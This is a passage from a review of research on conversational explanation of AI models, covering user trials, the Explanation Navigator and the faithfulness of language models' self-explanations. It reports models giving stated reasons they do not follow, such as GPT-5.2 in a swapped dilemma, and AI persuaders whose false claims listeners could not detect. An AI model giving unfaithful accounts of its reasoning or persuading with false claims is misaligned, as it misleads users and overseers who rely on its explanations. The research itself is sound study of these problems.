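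He and colleagues suggest that the conversation should show when the advice is doubtful. Their steered dialogue moved toward this by inviting people to compare their own reasons with the AI's, but it did not significantly improve trust or reliance compared with the plain menu dialogue.

### Smaller trials from 2026

Three trials from 2026 used newer language models but had few participants. In the largest, which is still in progress, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, 2026) asked 42 people to predict hourly bike rentals with the help of a model. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data so that it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in strong wind. Everyone saw charts of how each input affected the prediction. One group could also ask a language model about the charts, and the other was given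 written answers to common questions.

Participants practised on 16 cases with feedback. They then predicted new cases without the chat or the written answers and took a test on how the model worked and where it failed.

| Average | Written answers | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted rentals | 97.9 | 100.7 |
| Correct answers about how the model worked | 47% | 50% |
| Correct answers about where it failed | 31% | 34% |

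None of these differences was significant. Both groups beat the flawed model, whose average error was 120.6, but common sense about cycling or the feedback may explain this. Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a larger sample to change the result much. This is too confident, since a rough calculation from their figures shows that the chat could have lowered the average error by about 10 rentals or raised it by about 15. Participants also made only modest use of the available help, which limited how much they could learn from the chat.

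The other two trials compared chat with the same kind of dashboard that Slack and colleagues used. Krjutškov and colleagues had three energy specialists answer five questions with each tool. The specialists got all 15 answers right with the chat and 14 (93%) with the dashboard. All three found the chat easy and wanted to use it again, but they had used the dashboard first, so they had already practised the task.

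Barbu and colleagues recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds but discarded five responses that showed signs of AI assistance or other dishonest participation. The remaining five used both a chat and a dashboard, in varying order, to answer questions about a heart disease model. One question asked which input had contributed most to a particular patient's prediction. Four of the five answered correctly with the chat, but with the dashboard all five instead named the input that mattered most across all patients. The dashboard displayed both kinds of importance side by side, and two participants said they couldn't tell which one they were being asked about.

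The chat confused one participant about which model made the predictions. When asked to describe that model, the participant named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model that ran the conversation, but the predictions came from a small decision tree. Someone who makes this mistake may trust the predictions because the chat is articulate, or distrust them because chatbots make things up, though neither has any bearing on the decision tree's accuracy.

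The three participants whom Barbu and colleagues interviewed all wanted chat and dashboard in one tool. Five people are too few to settle whether chat or a dashboard is better, but they can reveal problems that a designer should fix. One participant pointed out that family doctors in Estonia don't have one of the model's inputs and measure cholesterol in different units. Changing the form of explanation would not fix either problem.

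Xuan and colleagues ran a larger trial in 2026 with Explanation Navigator, whose language model also calls explanation methods, but they designed it mainly to correct misunderstandings.

### Why the results differ

Dialogue seems to do best against alternatives that make information hard to find. TalkToModel was compared with a dashboard that took several steps to answer one question, and the question list was compared with a report that showed everything at once. Kruschel and colleagues instead compared their chat with short written answers to the questions people had asked in earlier tests. Once a designer knows the common questions, a chat may add little to a well-written page that answers them.

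The trials also measured different things. Slack and colleagues measured how well people looked up facts, the income study how well they predicted a model's output, and He and colleagues how well they made decisions with a model's advice. Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the next. A loan officer may quickly find out that accounts contributed −15 and still not know whether the lender's refusal was a mistake, because none of the explanations shows whether the model is right.

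Testing people as they learn may also matter. In the income study, people made a prediction, saw at once whether the model agreed, and then chose what to ask. A wrong prediction gave them a reason to ask a particular question. Both groups made predictions, so predicting alone can't explain why the question list did better, but it may have helped people choose useful questions. Participants in He and colleagues' study also made a decision first, but they were judging the applicant, which they could do without learning how the AI worked. Kruschel and colleagues' participants also had feedback but gained nothing measurable from the chat, so feedback is evidently not enough when people ask few questions.

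A menu shows people what they can ask, so even User A might click on a question about accounts, which A would probably never think to type. Free text lets people ask about exactly what puzzles them, if they know what that is. He and colleagues' language model displayed five sample questions, which gave its users some guidance. It also replaced scripted answers with fluent prose, so the trial can't show whether typing questions or reading fluent prose led people to accept more wrong advice.

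To find out, researchers could keep the language model and explanation methods the same and separately vary whether people click or type and whether they read scripted or freely written answers. They would need to test people after the chat has closed and include enough wrong advice to measure self-reliance. Until someone does this, a lender has better evidence for a short list of clickable questions than for an open chat.

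## Dialogue that detects and corrects misunderstanding

A conversational explainer can answer every question correctly without correcting a user's misunderstanding. Suppose the refused applicant sees the −15 for accounts, takes it to mean that six accounts are too few, and opens a seventh. The score falls from 27 to 22. The applicant then asks what would bring approval, and the explainer correctly replies that having exactly three accounts would. The applicant now knows what to do this time, but may still think that a negative contribution means a value is too low. The payment record seems to confirm this belief, because its contribution is also negative (−8) and a longer record does raise the score.

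A user's question can therefore reveal a false belief. If someone looking at the chart asks how many more accounts they need, a complete reply has to explain what the −15 means as well as give the best number of accounts. Model reconciliation corrects users' beliefs about the system, but here the user has misunderstood the explanation, which can lead to new mistakes about the system whenever they read another chart.

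### What people do when an explanation lacks the answer

To study such mistakes, Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. The participants studied three explanations of one applicant's score, one at a time: feature importance, a counterfactual and ICE curves. They tried to use each one to answer the four questions from the first section, such as which inputs counted most and what would get the applicant approved, but no single explanation was enough to answer all four.

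Participants mostly read what an explanation showed correctly, but they rarely noticed when the explanation lacked the answer. They guessed how the explanation worked and drew a conclusion from the guess.

| Explanation | Conclusion it does not support | Participants who drew it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | The sign and size of a contribution show how changing the input would affect the score | 4 of 9 |
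| Counterfactual | The inputs to change are the ones that counted most | 7 of 9 |
| Counterfactual | The direction of the change shows whether the current value helped or hurt | 4 of 9 |
| ICE curves | The size or shape of a curve shows how much the input counted | 9 of 9 |
| ICE curves | The curve's position at the current value shows whether that value helped or hurt | 6 of 9 |
| ICE curves | The same trends hold for other applicants | 9 of 9 |

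One participant thought the on-time payment rate was the most influential input because its curve was the steepest. The invented credit score shows why this reasoning is mistaken. For an applicant with a 3-year record and three accounts, the accounts curve falls by 5 points for each account more or fewer than three, while the years curve rises by only 4 points a year. The accounts curve is steeper, but the number of accounts contributed nothing to this applicant's score, and the short record lowered it by 8 points.

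Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky, after the "leaky abstractions" of software development, which are simplifications that hide details their users sometimes need. An explanation leaks when a user has to know a hidden detail to tell whether a conclusion is valid. The −15 hides that the lender penalises distance from three accounts. This misleads someone deciding whether to open another account, though not someone who just wants to know how much the number of accounts counted.

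Participants next saw a dashboard with all three explanations, which together answered every question. They often stayed with the explanation they found most intuitive, and either ignored the others or used them as confirmation. One participant thought the applicant's number of loans had helped the score because it was at the peak of its ICE curve, and became more confident because the counterfactual didn't change that number. Neither fact shows that the number of loans helped. In the invented score, three accounts are also at the peak of the curve, but their contribution is zero.

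Finally, participants questioned an ordinary conversational explainer, which ran whatever method suited each question. It gave them relevant information but did not explain why the explanation they had been reading could not provide it. After reading about feature importance, one participant still treated the inputs in the counterfactual as the important ones. Another still preferred to get the feature ranking from ICE curves.

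The interviews can't show how common such stubbornness is. Everyone took the stages in the same order, so they had already explained their interpretation aloud more than once before the chat. Someone who began with the chat might have been easier to correct.

### Refuting a belief and filling the gap

According to research on learning, correct information may not be enough because people can take in a new fact without noticing that it conflicts with something they already believe. A refutation text makes the conflict plain by stating the misconception, explaining why it is wrong and giving the correct account. Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schroeder and Kucera in support of such texts. They also cite Rich and colleagues, who found in 2017 that people revised misconceptions more successfully when a refutation included an explanation than when it only stated that the belief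 was wrong.

A refutation for the applicant might read: "The −15 does not mean you have too few accounts. It compares you with someone who has three, and having more or fewer than three lowers the score. This curve shows a seventh account would take you down to 22."

The last sentence of that reply relies on a second explanation, which someone has to choose. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, proposed pairing explanations so that each supplies what people tend to read into the other. The second explanation should add something new, perhaps at a different level of detail. It should repeat little of the first but share enough context for people to connect the two. One of the proposed measures is:

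information gain = information in the second explanation − information that both contain

A crude way to apply the formula is to count the questions each explanation answers, out of the applicant's four in the first section. Feature importance answers two and the ICE curve answers the other two, so adding the curve to feature importance gains two answers. The counterfactual answers only the question about approval, which the curve also answers, so adding the curve to the counterfactual gains one answer and adding the counterfactual to the curve gains none.

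The count misses some of what the framework requires. It counts no overlap between feature importance and the curve, although both describe the same applicant and inputs, and this shared context helps people connect them. The 2025 paper suggests several proxies for the amount of information, such as length or the number of inputs, but does not settle on one, so designers must still use judgement.

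The framework also had no user study, and the later interviews are evidence against its simplest form. The dashboard showed suitable pairs side by side, but people still misread them.

### The Explanation Navigator

Xuan and colleagues' answer is to combine the refutation with the second explanation. Their Explanation Navigator starts with one explanation on the screen, and the user asks about it in ordinary language. The software then follows four steps:

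1. A language model works out what the user wants to learn.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can supply this. For the check, it uses the designers' notes on each method's purpose, how the method works and what nobody can conclude from it.
3. If the explanation cannot supply the answer, the reply points this out and explains why.
4. The software runs a method that can answer the question, and the reply explains why that method is suitable.

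If the explanation on the screen is sufficient, the software answers from it and skips the last two steps. Ordinary code calculates all the values and draws the charts, so the language model can't make them up. The model can still choose the wrong method. It chose a suitable one for 83 of 100 questions sampled from the trial described below.

The second step detects a mismatch between a question and an explanation, which is only indirect evidence of a false belief. A user who asks which input matters most while looking at an ICE curve may already know that the curve can't show it, and so lose a few seconds reading a needless correction. A user who is sure of a misreading may ask nothing and so get no correction, which is more serious. The applicant who opened a seventh account before asking anything is an example.

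The designers' notes also include misreadings that turned up in the interviews. Anyone building a similar tool for other explanations would first have to find out how people misread them.

### What the trial found

Xuan and colleagues tested the system on 316 people, each of whom saw either feature importance or ICE curves. A comparison group got the explanation with a short note on what it showed. A second group used a chat that stopped after the third step, which the researchers call scope disclosure, and a third used the full system. People in the chat groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

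Everyone then took the ten-question quiz described earlier, which covered two new applicants. The right answer to the six unanswerable questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". During the quiz, people could still see the explanation but could no longer use the chat.

| Share of correct answers | Explanation and note | Scope disclosure | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
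| ICE curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Feature importance, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

All the gains in the table over the comparison group are statistically significant. With ICE curves, the full system also raised accuracy on answerable questions by 13.4 percentage points.

The chats evidently taught people to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, rather than merely to choose "cannot tell" more often. For feature importance, people who used the full system scored 65.7% on unanswerable questions and 80.4% on answerable ones, compared with 28.7% and 67.6% in the comparison group. If the comparison group had switched a random 52% of their answers to "cannot tell", their accuracy on unanswerable questions would also have risen to about 65.7%, but their accuracy on answerable questions would have fallen to about 32%.

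Some of the chat groups' gain may come from the instructions and practice rather than from the corrections. Everyone knew that the quiz would ask whether the chart gave enough information, but only the chat groups were asked to explore the chart's limits beforehand, with sample questions to help them. They also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the comparison group.

The comparison between the two chats avoids this problem because both groups had the same instructions and chatted for similar lengths of time (6.4 and 7.4 minutes). The full system beat scope disclosure on unanswerable questions by 16 points for feature importance and 26 points for ICE curves. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the second explanation provides a contrast. Someone who sees a ranking of inputs may find it easier to accept that an ICE curve doesn't rank them.

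This shows that a second explanation adds to a refutation. The study didn't test whether the refutation adds anything to a second explanation, because no group had a chat that supplied suitable explanations without pointing out the limits of the first. Xuan and colleagues left this condition out because it had failed in the interviews, but nine interviews are too little evidence to justify that. If such a chat had done as well as the full system, designers could drop the third step.

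Participants also took the quiz right after the chat, so the trial can't show whether they would read a similar chart correctly a month later. The quiz tested whether people understood the explanation, not whether they could predict the model's output without it. An applicant could pass by knowing that the −15 doesn't show whether to open or close accounts, and still not know that the score peaks at three accounts.

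With feature importance, scope disclosure helped people understand the explanation better but lowered their satisfaction, in that they rated it as less detailed than the comparison group did. The rating was significantly higher with the full system than with scope disclosure. There were no such differences for ICE curves. A lender who judged explanations by satisfaction alone might remove warnings that were helping people understand.

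### When a language model explains itself

In the Explanation Navigator, the language model explains a separate credit model, and program code calculates the facts. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should help people understand the language model itself. In this approach, called agentic interpretability, the model estimates what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses these estimates over many turns to help the user build a better mental model of the language model. It also takes the initiative, for example by clarifying something the user hasn't asked about.

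Kim and colleagues argue for modelling the user partly on grounds of efficiency, since a system with no information about its user has to guess what to explain or explain everything at length. In earlier methods, understanding is mostly a means to something else, such as fixing a model. Kim and colleagues also value it for its own sake, and they fear that people will fall further behind as models improve.

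Chess is one of their examples. Researchers have already taught grandmasters some of the concepts that the chess program AlphaZero uses. A conversational version might discover that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, and then set puzzles just beyond the player's current ability.

To evaluate such teaching, Kim and colleagues suggest choosing a property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it would refuse a request, and having users predict it for new requests after the conversation. This prediction task would expose a model that leaves people satisfied but no better informed. For a chess concept that nobody can check directly, researchers could measure whether the player's rating improves.

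### Whether self-explanations are faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the output. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, object that a language model's reasons may be fluent without being faithful. *Explanations as Dialogues* gives the example of David, who has told a travel assistant that he likes the outdoors and is bringing a child. The assistant recommends a destination and cites both facts as its reasons. David can't tell whether those facts determined the recommendation or the assistant came up with the reasons afterwards. A system that models its user has more personal details to cite, so its reasons may be more convincing whether or not they are faithful.

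Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such reasons help to predict what a model does next. They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each of 18 language models answered one case and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to the second case, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

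gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that self-explanations contain some information that other models don't have.

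However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

The predictors in this research were language models, and people may benefit much less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could be due to chance, while confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of five. The explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the next question. Sometimes a plausible detail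 led people to abandon a correct prediction. For example, after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, one participant wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

Research on whether models know their own workings is also divided:

- *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites an experiment on sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted other models'.
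- *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier, working only from the input, matched the models' apparent self-knowledge in the tasks it studied.
- *Introspective Coupling* (2026) supports the other side. It trained models to predict how they would respond to altered inputs. Their behaviour shifted during training, and their predictions fitted the new behaviour better than the fixed answers they had trained on.
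- *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for models that carry out tasks as agents as sparse overall.

Kim and colleagues accept that models have little insight into why they sometimes do well and sometimes badly. They suggest that the user and the model could investigate this together, with the user proposing hypothetical inputs and the model responding to them. This is more promising than asking the model for reasons, because each response shows the user how the model behaves, which the user can compare with the model's description of itself.

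### Conversations that take different paths

Zhu and colleagues also object that the user's questions become part of the explanation. Two people who ask different questions get different accounts of the same model, which makes results hard to reproduce and methods hard to compare. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and offer two remedies.

The first is a written summary at the end of each conversation, which the user can check and share. It would help one person catch a misunderstanding, but summaries of different conversations may still contradict each other.

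The second is to let language models play the user during development, which is cheap and repeatable. But when Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions, explanations raised the models' accuracy by roughly 15 to 30 percentage points on average, compared with 2 points for people. Part of the difference is probably because the models, unlike the people, could decline to guess. Even on the questions that people answered, though, the models' predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A teaching method that works on simulated users may therefore do little for real users.

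### Persuading instead of informing

A system with information about its user's beliefs could use it to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy questions. The AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them.

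Knowing the listener does not seem to have been the main reason the AI systems were persuasive. They averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system's replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than coached debaters.

The listeners' inability to judge those claims is more worrying for explainable AI. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation (a correlation of 0.05). Feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. A user who feels well taught by a long self-explanation may therefore have learned false things. The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, but people often act on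 an explanation the same day.

Evidence on tailoring is mixed. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) cite one study in which fitting political arguments to people's backgrounds or views added little, and another in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive. In their own trial, 992 people discussed relationship advice with a language model on five consecutive days. Their views of the AI's competence, usefulness and closeness changed mainly through repeated use, not personalisation, but personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information. The trial did not test whether anyone understood the model better.

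Kim and colleagues reply that most advanced models do not yet show severe, overt deception, so now is a good time to learn from them. For high-stakes work, such as auditing a model for hidden goals, they recommend examining its internals directly. They also imagine researchers questioning a model while altering its internals, to see whether its explanation matches what happens. This could expose a false explanation, but it requires access to the model's internals.

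Ordinary users need a way to check a language model's explanations without looking inside the model. Such a check could build on the Explanation Navigator, in which a language model handles the wording and program code supplies the facts. When a language model gives a reason for its answer, software could change the relevant detail, run the question again and show the user both answers. Swapping the men and women in the dilemma would have shown at once that GPT-5.2 did not follow its stated principle.
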